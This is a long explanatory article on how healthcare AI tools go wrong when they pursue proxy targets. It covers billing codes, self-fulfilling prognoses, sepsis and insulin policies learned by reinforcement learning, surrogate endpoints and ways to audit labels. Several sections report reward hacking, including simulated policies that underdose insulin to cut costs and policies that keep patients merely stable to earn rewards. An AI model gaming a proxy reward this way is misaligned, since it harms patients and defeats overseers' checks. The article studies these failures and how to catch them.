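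The main figures for hospital stays come from insurers, who have an interest in paying less. An analysis of claims from about 62 million members, done for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association and summarised in HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*, found that inpatient costs per member rose by 9% from 2023 to 2024. The analysts attributed about a fifth of that rise to more intensive coding. The growth in complex cases was concentrated in 10% of hospitals. ACDIS's *AI scribes indicate a shift in coding intensity and reimbursement* reports that the insurers want more oversight of hospitals that use AI tools.

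The rival explanation is that the earlier records were incomplete. Trilliant Health suggests that doctors may have billed too little because their notes were incomplete or they feared breaking the law against false claims. Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* also raises the possibility of better documentation. On this view, the new label corrects the old one. Billing data can't show which explanation is right, because honest correction and exaggeration both produce higher codes. A reviewer would have to compare the codes with independent evidence, such as blood tests or recordings of the appointments.

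Even accurate new codes can make a hospital's results look better, as with Sentara's Regard software. If every hospital recorded 10% more illness, analysts could recalculate expected deaths and lengths of stay, and the rankings would barely change. If only a tenth of hospitals did so, they would move up the rankings without improving care.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Some labels change care in a way that makes them look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital reserves it for the patients a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that people with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But these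 tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

In a hypothetical example of what happens to the model's accuracy, there are 100 patients with each type of tumour, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumour | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
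| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumour | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Share of survivors with the better prediction | 60/100 = 0.60 | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| Share of deaths with the worse prediction | 60/100 = 0.60 | 80/120 = 0.67 |
| Area under the curve | 0.60 | 0.71 |

When a model can make only two predictions, the area under the curve is the average of the two shares above it. This measure of accuracy improves even though the new policy kills 20 more patients, because withdrawing treatment increases the difference between survivors and the dead, which makes it easier for the model to separate them.

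Checking calibration, which means comparing predicted with actual rates, would detect the change. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either no one's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment makes no difference. Poor calibration after launch is therefore a sign that something changed, but not necessarily for the worse. If doctors give effective drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of them will have one. Using the model will have saved lives, but its predictions will look too high and the area under the curve may fall.

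These proofs cover a simple case in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could raise the area under the curve by more than 0.1 even when treatment effects were not unusually large.

Retraining can make the error permanent. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get the machine, and they die. The next version of the model is trained on those deaths and predicts 0%, which also passes the calibration check. If ECMO meanwhile improves enough to save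 such patients, the hospital won't find out.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a prediction that they would do poorly. This would only partly help, because doctors may have made those exceptions for patients who looked stronger than their records indicated.

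The radiotherapy and ECMO cases are thought experiments, so they show how the harm could arise but not how often it does. The conditions for it exist in practice, because doctors use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, partly to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly. This spares those patients side effects if treatment is futile, but if it would have helped some of them, their deaths will still look like evidence that the score was right.

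## What do treatment policies learn from an imperfect reward?

A risk score leaves a doctor or insurer to decide how to respond, but reinforcement learning can produce a policy, or rule for choosing treatments, that makes the recommendation. If the program learns to maximise a reward that is a poor proxy for recovery, the error directly affects which treatments it recommends.

### Learning from other people's decisions

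Much of this research concerns sepsis, because doctors have to adjust the treatment repeatedly and intensive care units keep detailed records. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, use a typical set-up with 7,501 patients. The state is a summary of the patient's condition in a given hour, made from 46 recorded variables. The actions are combinations of five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), which makes 25 in all. The program looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

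$$J(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in hour $t$ and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A program that recommends treatments learns from records of what doctors did, because nobody would let it try random doses on patients. The records don't show what would have happened under the program's own choices, and they can be misleading about the choices doctors made. For example, doctors give vasopressors to the sickest patients, often for reasons the record doesn't capture. These patients are also the most likely to die, so a program could wrongly learn that vasopressors cause death.

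A policy can also overrate rare treatments. If three patients received an unusual dose and all survived, its estimated survival rate is 100%. A program that selects the highest estimate will choose that dose over a standard one that 80% of 5,000 patients survived. Newer methods lower the estimates for treatments with little data, or avoid those treatments altogether. Zhao's review of the field, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), warns that these methods can't correct for causes missing from the records.

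### How two patients can outweigh 98

Researchers also have to use old records to judge the finished policy. In the intensive-care discharge study by Lejarza and colleagues, off-policy evaluation meant simulating what would have happened to patients. The main alternative, importance sampling, relies on patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. Each patient $i$ gets a weight, and the estimated value of the policy is a weighted average of the total rewards $G_i$:

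$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $b(a_t \mid s_t)$ is how often doctors chose treatment $a_t$ for patients in state $s_t$, and $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is how often the new policy would. If the policy recommends only one treatment in each state, a patient whose doctor ever chose a different one has a weight of zero. Each remaining patient's weight is roughly the number of similar patients they represent.

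In an invented set of 20,000 patients, each patient has ten treatment decisions. For about 900 of them, the policy recommends a treatment that doctors choose 80% of the time. The chance of a match at all ten decisions is $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, so 98 of these patients count, with a weight of about 9 each. For the other 19,100, the policy recommends a treatment that doctors choose 40% of the time. Only about one in 9,500 matches at all ten decisions, which leaves two patients with a weight of about 9,500 each.

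Those two patients carry 95% of the total weight. If both survived, the policy's estimated survival rate is at least 95%, whatever happened to the other 98. If one of them died, the estimate is about 50%. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, is 2.2 patients.

Zhao recommends that researchers report this figure and try several estimation methods. Simulation avoids extreme weights but can give wrong estimates if the simulated patients don't respond as real ones would. Other methods combine simulation with weighting. Even if all the methods agree, their estimates may contain the same error because they rely on the same records.

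### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors to patients with sepsis. It sorted patients into a limited set of states, and its reward depended on whether they were alive after 90 days. Off-policy evaluation suggested that it was better than the doctors. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) recounts the dispute that followed.

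Survival is close to what patients want from treatment, but as a reward it arrives only once, long after dozens of decisions, and doesn't show which of them mattered. It is also an imperfect measure of treatment, since a strong patient may survive poor care and a very sick one may die despite the best. In 2019 Jeter and colleagues reanalysed the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and found that its policy was sensitive to how the researchers had divided patients into states, and that its apparent advantage over doctors came partly from the method of evaluation. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues responded in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) with further details of their work, and maintained that the system had shown how reinforcement learning could make useful recommendations.

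Gottesman and colleagues published guidelines for the field the same year. As Singh and colleagues summarise them, a program trained on a single late reward will exploit any shortcut in the data, including quirks in how hospitals produced the records.

Later researchers have changed the method more than the kind of evidence. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a continuous space instead of dividing patients into a fixed set of states. Doctors had given vasopressors to 10.7% of patients in the first two hours after sepsis began, and the learned policy would have raised this to 14.1%. Mortality was mostly lower when doctors' doses were close to the recommended ones. This is weak evidence for the policy, because patients with a straightforward illness may both receive predictable doses and survive.

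Researchers have also changed the reward. When Xu and colleagues test survival as a reward, they count only deaths before discharge from intensive care. They argue that if the reward counts a death 60 days after discharge, the program may learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. Excluding later deaths makes it easier to connect a death with a treatment, but it has the same weakness as the hospital death rates of the 1980s, because a treatment that keeps a patient alive just long enough to leave would earn the full reward.

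Singh and colleagues, who work for the company Altitude, prefer frequent rewards for measurable progress. For chronic diseases, they propose targets such as a blood pressure below 130/80, in tiers based on a Medicare payment model due to start in July 2026. They see a payer's use of similar targets as support for their approach, but it is also a reason for caution, because clinics have the most to gain from gaming the numbers that determine their pay. So far they have tested the approach only on synthetic patients.

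### Saving money on insulin

A simulator can show what a bad reward does because, unlike hospital records, it provides the true reward for every policy. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses a simulator of a patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the policy receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and sets the next dose.

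Pan and colleagues used the risk to the patient's health as the proxy reward and the cost of treatment as the true reward, taking the view of a patient who can't afford the safest care. Larger models reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and treatment became more expensive overall. At the study's prices of $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin, extra insulin saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 units to prevent one visit.

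Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the two rewards, so that the proxy measured cost and the true reward measured health. The program saved money by giving too little insulin, and glucose levels went far outside the healthy range. Pan and colleagues had included hospital visits for dangerously low blood sugar in the cost. Too little insulin makes blood sugar high, so including those visits may have done little to discourage underdosing.

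The table gives the health scores from this experiment and from a later one by Liu and colleagues. Scores are in thousands, and closer to zero is better.

| Policy | Laidlaw's experiment | Liu's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy, standing for existing practice | −72.6 | −79.7 |
| Trained on cost alone | −599.0 | – |
| Trained on cost, with a penalty for unfamiliar situations | −47.6 | −49.7 |
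| The same, with a better estimate of what is unfamiliar | – | −48.3 |
| Trained on cost, against the worst plausible true reward | – | −48.2 |
| Trained on health itself | −43.4 | – |

Training on cost alone made the score eight times worse than the base policy's. To fix this, Laidlaw and colleagues kept cost as the reward but penalised the program for leading the patient into situations that are rare under the base policy. This closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on health itself.

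The penalty has to apply to unusual situations as well as unusual doses. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised only unusual doses, the best score was −73.4, slightly worse than the base policy's. Hundreds of slightly low doses in a row can leave the patient with dangerously high blood sugar, even though each one looks harmless.

They chose the strength of the penalty by checking the true reward, which a hospital couldn't do. Liu and colleagues tried to avoid needing that check. Their method considers every possible true reward with a given correlation to the proxy under existing practice, then trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In the glucose task it scored only 1.5 points better than the earlier remedy. Most of that gain seems to come from a better estimate of which situations were unfamiliar, since the earlier remedy did almost as well when it used the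 same estimate.

The assumed correlation affected the results far more than the choice of method did. With a correlation of 0.6 or below, the policy was worse for the patient than the base policy. The best score, −33.3, came at 0.8, but Liu and colleagues' worst-case selection rule picked 0.9, which scored −48.2.

They suggest that designers could estimate the correlation from a sample of cases where the true reward is known. With 100 independent cases and an estimate of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.58 to 0.79. Designers who cautiously assumed a value near the bottom of that range could end up with a policy worse than existing practice.

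### Asking someone which treatment went better

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method for correcting the reward itself. The method trains a policy on the proxy reward, then pairs stretches of that policy's treatment with stretches of treatment under a reference policy. A judge picks the better of each pair. The method uses these choices to learn a correction to add to the proxy, mainly lowering the reward for behaviour that the proxy had overrated, and then repeats the cycle.

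In the glucose task, the repaired reward produced better policies than the reference policy and every alternative tested, including the kind of penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues used. These policies did almost as well as policies trained on health itself. But when a new policy was trained on the repaired reward for much longer than in the repair process, the patient's health got worse again.

The judge was also a program, which compared the stretches using the true reward, with some random error. Each round of the glucose task took 1,521 comparisons, and each stretch covered nearly a week of treatment. At a minute per comparison, a doctor would need about 25 hours for one round. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting so many judgements from experts would be prohibitively expensive, so it is unclear how well the method would work with real doctors, who might disagree or miss a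 slow deterioration.

### Stable but no better

Xu and colleagues studied real intensive-care records of sepsis, mechanical ventilation and dialysis. Researchers in this area often combine a large reward for survival with smaller rewards during treatment for stable vital signs. Xu and colleagues report that policies trained this way learn to collect the smaller rewards by keeping patients in a safe state without helping them improve.

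Suppose a program receives 1 point for every hour that a patient's health score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.5. If she stays in the hospital at 0.6 for 48 hours, the program receives 48 points. If she improves to 0.9 and leaves after 24 hours, it receives only 24. Unless the reward for survival makes up the difference, the program scores higher by keeping her in the hospital at 0.6.

Their alternative, medR, rewards changes in health:

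$$r_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t - \lambda\,C(a_t)$$

$\Phi_t$ is the health score at hour $t$, $C(a_t)$ measures how intensive the treatment is, and $\lambda$ sets how much that intensity counts. Without the treatment term and the discount $\gamma$, the rewards over a whole stay add up to the final score minus the first. The patient who stays at 0.6 now adds nothing to the total, and the one who improves to 0.9 adds 0.3. The program also can't gain by letting a patient deteriorate and then rescuing her.

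This works only as well as the health score. If the score rises with blood pressure, a vasopressor can raise it without treating the infection, and the cost term prevents that only if $\lambda$ is large enough. By a known theorem, adding such differences to a reward doesn't change which policy is best under the original reward. But Xu and colleagues took survival out of the reward and used it only to choose between candidate rewards, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy under medR saves the most lives.

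They also multiply the health score by a factor that shrinks over time, to discourage unnecessarily long stays. Once the factor has fallen to a half, an improvement from 0.6 to 0.9 is worth 0.15 instead of 0.3. This brings back some of the pressure of a length-of-stay target and rewards the program less for helping patients who recover slowly.

The evidence that policies keep patients in the same condition is indirect. Xu and colleagues inferred this from two sets of scores. First, the combined rewards tracked survival well but did poorly on a measure of efficient improvement. Second, policies trained on those rewards had lower off-policy scores in ventilation and dialysis. The efficiency measure compares a reward with what happened to patients under their doctors' decisions, so it doesn't show what a trained policy would do. Xu and colleagues also used this measure, among others, to select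 medR's own reward.

The off-policy scores have problems too, partly because a language model wrote the reward used to calculate them. In ventilation, the combined reward scored −24.3 and the two versions of medR scored about −19 and −18. In dialysis, the combined reward scored −35.6 and medR scored −34.7 or −39.5, depending on which language model had written its reward, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. Xu and colleagues report that medR scored 77% better than doctors in sepsis, but this is a difference in score on the language model's reward and doesn't mean that 77% fewer patients would die.

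In the sepsis records of patients who survived, medR's recommendations matched the doctors' in 28% of hours. If matches were independent across hours, about one of the 7,501 patients would match for seven hours in a row. Matches probably cluster, and importance sampling can use partial matches if a policy's recommendations are partly random. Even so, few records can be used to judge a policy this different from existing practice.

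### When a penalty is not enough

Zhao warns that using length of stay as a reward can favour premature discharge. Designers can add a penalty for harm, but then they must choose its size. Zhao therefore argues that studies should test other plausible rewards in their main analysis. If a small change to the reward produces a very different policy, Zhao concludes that researchers have found a problem with how the reward is specified and have not identified the best policy.

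The intensive-care discharge policy comes close to this description, since it shortened the average stay under one penalty for failed discharges and lengthened it under a higher penalty. We can't tell from the records which penalty is right, because that depends on how many days in intensive care are justified to prevent a failed discharge.

Designers should rule out some actions completely, as Zhao recommends, because a large enough reward can outweigh even a large penalty. Suppose a program gets 1 point for each bed-day it saves and loses 50 for sending home a patient who can't breathe without supplemental oxygen. It will send her home whenever the predicted saving is more than 50 bed-days, so patients with the longest expected stays are most at risk.

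Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty, because someone has to specify them too. For example, a ban on discharging patients who need oxygen protects only those whose need is in the record. But it is easier to agree that such a discharge is unacceptable than on how many bed-days preventing it is worth, so there is still a case for a ban.

### From records to patients

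The glucose findings come entirely from a simulator, and the findings on sepsis, ventilation, dialysis and intensive-care discharge come from old records. None of these studies used its policy to treat patients. Zhao says that prospective evaluations are scarce across the field and that most treatment research stops at developing policies from past data.

Zhao recommends testing a policy on records from other hospitals, then running it alongside doctors without showing them its recommendations, before it affects care. Researchers should next let a limited number of doctors see the recommendations, and finally run a controlled trial where the risks allow. Doctors may ignore or change the advice, so such a trial would test how they and the software work together, which researchers can't learn from old records.

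Researchers have gone further with phone programs that encourage healthy behaviour. HeartSteps researchers helped establish trials that repeatedly randomise prompts for the same person, which is acceptable because a badly timed suggestion to take a walk does little harm. The reward in such programs is often a short-term change in behaviour, and Zhao notes that improving it may not bring lasting health benefits.

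## How can a bad proxy be caught before a tool is used?

A hospital can test whether a tool has the right target before the tool affects any patient. Some tests need only existing records, while others need past trial results or a live feed of patient data. The simplest test is a label audit, which compares what the tool predicts with what staff need to know.

### Auditing the label

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, draw on work with dozens of organisations, including hospitals and insurers. They found that biased models usually had the wrong target, and much less often had the right target but predicted it badly for some groups. No automated check can reveal a wrong target, because a model may predict it very accurately. Somebody has to decide what the right one would be. An audit then takes five steps:

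1. Write down the decision that the tool will inform and the concept behind it, such as a patient's need for nursing at home.
2. Specify the ideal label, including who should record it. Kernahan and colleagues suggest deciding, for example, whether it should come from doctors or from laboratory results.
3. Find out which variable the model actually predicts. Staff may not know. In the playbook's example they call their tool a "risk engine", and only the developer's promotional material reveals that it predicts next year's costs.
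4. Measure something close to the ideal label that the model never saw in training.
5. Sort patients by score, then compare that measure between groups of patients with the same score.

Comparing what staff need to know with what a tool measures can be enough to raise suspicion of a bad proxy. Some hospitals, for example, use a mobility score called 6-Clicks to help decide where patients go after discharge. Staff need to know whether a patient can live at home without help, but the score measures movement and daily activities. Obermeyer and colleagues rate the risk of bias as high because poor mobility causes more difficulty for people who lack income.

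An example with invented figures illustrates the last two steps. A hospital uses a tool that predicts patients' costs to choose who gets nursing visits after discharge. To audit the tool, the hospital phones former patients and asks how many days they needed help washing, dressing or taking medicines during their first 90 days at home.

| Predicted cost | Actual cost, town patients | Actual cost, rural patients | Days needing help, town | Days needing help, rural |
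|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $2,050 | $1,950 | 5 | 9 |
| $5,000 | $5,100 | $4,900 | 12 | 19 |
| $10,000 | $9,900 | $10,100 | 25 | 36 |

The model forecasts cost about equally well for rural and town patients, so it would pass an ordinary accuracy check. But at every score, rural patients need more help than town patients, perhaps because living far from a clinic keeps their costs down. A town patient who needs 19 days of help would score about $7,700. If the hospital offers visits to everyone who scores above $7,000, she gets them, but a rural patient with the same need and a score of $5,000 does not.

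The audit needs enough patients at each score. If the standard deviation across patients is 15 days, the seven-day gap in the middle row has a margin of error of about three days with 200 patients per group. With 20 per group, the margin is about nine days, so the hospital couldn't tell whether the gap was real.

Which errors matter depends on the decision. When a nursing visit for one patient means another goes without, the hospital should compare patients' need at each score. In emergency triage, an examination can be quick, and the worst error is to miss someone who is critically ill. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore asked emergency doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would not want to miss. The existing triage index detected those conditions more often in white patients than in Black patients. In *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing clinical risk models, the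 measure of error also depends on who reads a score and what action follows.

### Errors that cancel out

A model's predictions can be right on average even when they are wrong for almost every patient. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort patients into "pockets" whose records predict the outcome in similar ways. They then check the model's average error in each pocket, using different patients from those used to form the pockets.

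Modenesi and colleagues tried this on synthetic data from the study by Obermeyer and colleagues that showed cost was a biased label for need. They converted the cost-based score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, which averaged 1.35, close to the actual average of 1.36. But the predictions were 0.78 conditions too low in the sickest of five groups, which held a third of the records, and 0.19 to 0.72 too high in the other four.

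The pockets also help explain the racial gap. The sickest pocket held 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of white patients' records, so an error that affected both groups affected Black patients more. But within that pocket, the score still underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than white patients'. Raising every score in the pocket would correct the shared error but not this gap.

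The method can't detect bias in the outcome it uses as a check. It worked here because the data contained a better measure than cost. For some patients the outcome can't be observed, as when doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest and nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) checks calibration only where the outcome is known, and compares the other predictions with experts' judgements. This is a sensible compromise, but if the experts are too pessimistic, a model that shares their pessimism will still score well.

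### When a correlated proxy kills

A hospital that wants to shorten stays can easily find records linking shorter stays to better outcomes. *Evaluation of the association of length of stay in hospital and outcomes* examined 32,270 discharges from one English hospital. The odds of one readmission were more than twice as high for patients who stayed longer than 4.3 days as for those who stayed between 1.2 and 4.3 days, even after adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness. But doctors chose when these patients left, so the correlation doesn't show what would happen if the hospital deliberately shortened stays.

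Regulators relied on this inference when they approved drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption. It enrolled only heart attack survivors whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate, from 3.5% to 8.3%.

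The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* attributes 43 deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo to arrhythmia, the cause of death the drugs were meant to prevent. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were equally common in both groups, so doctors who watched only for side effects would have had no warning. The harm became clear because the trial counted deaths and had a placebo group.

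Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, after "surrogate endpoint", the term for a proxy that replaces a clinical outcome in a trial. Hsiao and Parast write in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) that the mistake over these drugs led to thousands of deaths. They also describe a surrogate that worked. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the leukaemia drug imatinib early because it improved patients' blood counts, and later studies confirmed that it prolonged survival.

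### Testing a surrogate

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for telling good surrogates from bad ones. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, uses them as four conditions:

- The treatment improves the outcome.
- The treatment improves the proxy.
- The proxy and the outcome are correlated.
- After adjustment for the proxy, the treatment has no significant effect on the outcome.

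Checking these conditions requires a trial that measured both the proxy and the outcome. The CAST drugs fail immediately because they made the outcome worse. A discharge programme could meet the first three conditions but fail the last. Among patients who stayed four days, those under usual care left because they had recovered, while some of those under a programme that hurries discharge needed a fifth day. The two groups' outcomes differ even though their stays were the same length, so length of stay doesn't capture the programme's full effect on patients.

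Meeting the criteria is weaker evidence about a proxy than failing them. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* notes that single trials often lack the statistical power to test the last condition, so a small trial may miss a remaining effect. Patients' frailty can also affect both their length of stay and their recovery. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criteria don't account for such common causes, so meeting them doesn't prove that a treatment works through the proxy.

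Instead of a pass or fail, researchers can estimate the share of the treatment effect that the proxy explains:

$$P = 1 - \frac{\beta_{\text{adj}}}{\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the treatment's total effect on the outcome, and $\beta_{\text{adj}}$ is the effect that remains after adjustment for the proxy. If a programme prevents 4 deaths per 1,000 patients and adjustment leaves 1, the proxy accounts for 75% of the benefit. If the programme instead prevents 6 deaths by improving the proxy but causes 2 in some other way, the total is still 4, but the remaining effect is −2 and the calculated share is 150%. A true share can't exceed 100%, so such a figure can be a sign of hidden harm. When the benefit and harm nearly cancel out, the total is close to zero and the ratio is too unstable to use.

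In a meta-analysis, researchers compare effects on the proxy with effects on the outcome across many trials, then calculate $R^2$, the proportion of the variation in outcome effects that the proxy effects predict. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, also describe the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the proxy that would justify concluding that the outcome improved. If each one-point gain on the proxy predicts a half-point gain in the outcome, give or take 0.8 points in a new trial, the proxy would have to improve by more than 1.6 points.

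A high $R^2$ can make a hospital metric look like a better proxy than it is. *Heart Failure and All-Cause Hospitalizations in Patients With Heart Failure* found that treatments' effects on heart-failure admissions predicted their effects on all admissions with an $R^2$ of 90.1%. But heart-failure admissions made up just under half of all admissions in these trials, so the two measures were certain to be correlated to some extent. Few treatments reduced heart-failure admissions by enough to make a large fall in total admissions very likely. The comparison also doesn't show whether fewer admissions meant better health.

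A proxy that was reliable in past trials may fail in the next one. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the proxy but harms patients. Within each treatment group, patients with better proxy values must have better outcomes. The treatment must not worsen the proxy. Among patients with the same proxy value, those who get the treatment must do at least as well as those who don't. Researchers who record only the proxy in a new study can check the second condition but have to assume the other two.

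Hsiao and Parast therefore estimate how likely harm is. Their method uses past trials to model how much the relationship between proxy and outcome varies. It then draws many plausible relationships for the new trial, perhaps 500, and calculates the treatment's effect on the outcome under each one. If the effect is harmful in 60 of 500 draws, the estimated probability of harm is 12%. They call this the "resilience probability", and a higher value means harm is more likely. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes an earlier version that needs only one past trial, but researchers have to assume how much the relationship could vary. Neither version would help much with discharge software yet, because evaluations of that software have rarely measured what happened to patients afterwards.

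### Did the prediction come before the decision?

Even a model with a sensible label may flag only problems that staff have already recognised. To test for this, a hospital needs timestamps for every score and for every order, test or note that the model uses. The hospital decides what counts as the first sign that a clinician has recognised the problem, discards all later scores and measures accuracy again. Epic's original sepsis alert did no better than guessing on this test at Michigan.

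Discharge tools need the same test, since models such as Hartford's use doctors' orders as inputs. Suppose a tool correctly flags 80 patients who will go home tomorrow, but doctors have already ordered take-home medicines for 50 of them, so only 30 of the flags could have prompted a decision. The tool could therefore be accurate enough to forecast free beds but not useful enough to help doctors decide whom to discharge.

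Early predictions are harder for any model, so developers should check whether a version retrained without the suspect inputs loses less accuracy on them. The test also relies on timestamps that show when doctors made their decisions. If a doctor makes a decision at 9:00 but enters the order at 11:00, a score from 10:00 will wrongly count as coming before the decision.

### Changing the target to see who is affected

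Hospitals often have several reasonable targets for a model to predict. A discharge tool could predict the day a patient leaves, the day a doctor first records that she is medically fit to leave, or whether she would spend the next 30 days alive and at home. A developer can train the same model on each target, keep the inputs and the number of recommendations fixed, and count how many patients' recommendations change.

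If two versions of a model trained on different targets each select 100 patients and have 62 in common, the second version has replaced 38 of the first version's patients. Some would have been replaced even if the target had stayed the same, so the developer should also retrain the model on the original target with a different sample of patients. If that replaces only 10 patients, the choice of target probably accounts for most of the 38.

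Counting the patients whose priority status changes reveals more than comparing group totals. When Obermeyer and colleagues changed the label from cost to chronic conditions, the Black share of the priority group rose by about 13 percentage points. At least 13 of every 100 places must have gone to someone new, but the number could be much higher because swaps between patients of the same race don't alter the share. Comparing more than one kind of group also helps. In the synthetic data, Modenesi and colleagues found that a model trained on cost overestimated women's illness by 0.73 conditions more than men's, while the model trained on health had no such gap.

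If the recommendations barely change from one target to another, the hospital doesn't need to debate which target to use, though all of them may share a fault. Cost and recorded diagnoses, for instance, both miss people who can't get an appointment. If many recommendations change, the number of changes doesn't show which target is best, but doctors could review the records of the patients on whom the versions disagree. That would take much less time than reviewing every patient's records.

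### Groups for whom the proxy points the wrong way

A proxy may give the right answer for patients overall and the wrong one for a particular group. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, presents a method for finding such groups, designed for online experiments in which a company shows a change to some users and not to others. It needs a collection of past experiments that recorded the proxy, the long-term outcome and the segment to which each user belonged. The method gives each proxy a reliability score:

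$$R = 0.6\,C + 0.2\,D + 0.2\,(1-F)$$

$C$ is the correlation between effects on the proxy and effects on the outcome, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. $D$ is the share of experiments in which the two effects had the same sign. $F$, the fragility rate, is the share of segments in which the proxy moved in the opposite direction from the overall outcome.

Amudala tested the method on 50 simulated experiments made by dividing up advertising data, and on 30 more simulated from a video service's data. The best proxies scored 0.80 for advertising and 0.62 for video, with fragility rates of 13% and 68%. Decisions based on them agreed with the long-term outcome 98% of the time on average. However, the outcome favoured the change in all 50 advertising experiments and 29 of the 30 video ones, so approving every change without looking at any proxy would have done just as well.

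Hospitals would also have to change the definition of fragility, because PROXIMA compares a segment's proxy with the outcome for everyone rather than with the segment's own outcome. The table applies PROXIMA's definition to an invented trial of a discharge programme in which recoveries rise by 0.7 per 100 patients overall.

| Patients | Number | Days saved per patient | Change in recoveries per 100 | Does PROXIMA flag the group? | Does the proxy match the group's own outcome? |
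|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otherwise healthy | 700 | 0.5 | +2 | No | Yes |
| Frail | 200 | 0.8 | −3 | No | **No** |
| Waiting for a nursing home | 100 | −0.2 | −1 | Yes | Yes |

A hospital needs to know that the programme harms frail patients while shortening their stays, but PROXIMA misses this because days saved and overall recoveries both rose. It also wrongly flags patients waiting for a nursing home, for whom the proxy correctly indicates a worse result. Comparing each group's proxy with that group's own outcome would fix both errors, but small groups can show the wrong sign by chance, and Amudala's method doesn't correct for the number of groups it examines. Few hospitals have run enough experiments to use the method.

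### Running the tool in silence

In a silent trial, the tool makes predictions about current patients, but staff don't see the predictions. The hospital needs a live data feed and a way to find out what later happened to each patient. The hospital can then learn whether the inputs arrive on time, how accurate the tool is on its own patients and how many alerts each ward would receive. Since nobody acts on the alerts, they can't cause the outcomes they predict.

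A silent trial also lets the hospital collect a label that is missing from its records. Each morning, a doctor who hasn't seen the predictions could note which patients are fit to leave. The hospital could then check whether the tool predicts fitness for discharge or only discharge itself.

The silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the alerts. Suppose the tool would have given 100 patients a green alert, and the doctor judged 70 of them fit to go home. If staff use alerts only as a reminder to examine the patient, the other 30 will stay. If a busy team trusts the alerts, up to 30 people will go home too early. The trial's results would be the same in both cases. Zhao warns that overreliance on software and fatigue from too many alerts can cause harm even when a model is accurate on its own, and that recommendations may change what staff write in the record. To measure these effects,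 a hospital has to show the predictions to some clinicians and not others, then compare what happens to their patients.

### Before anyone pursues the number

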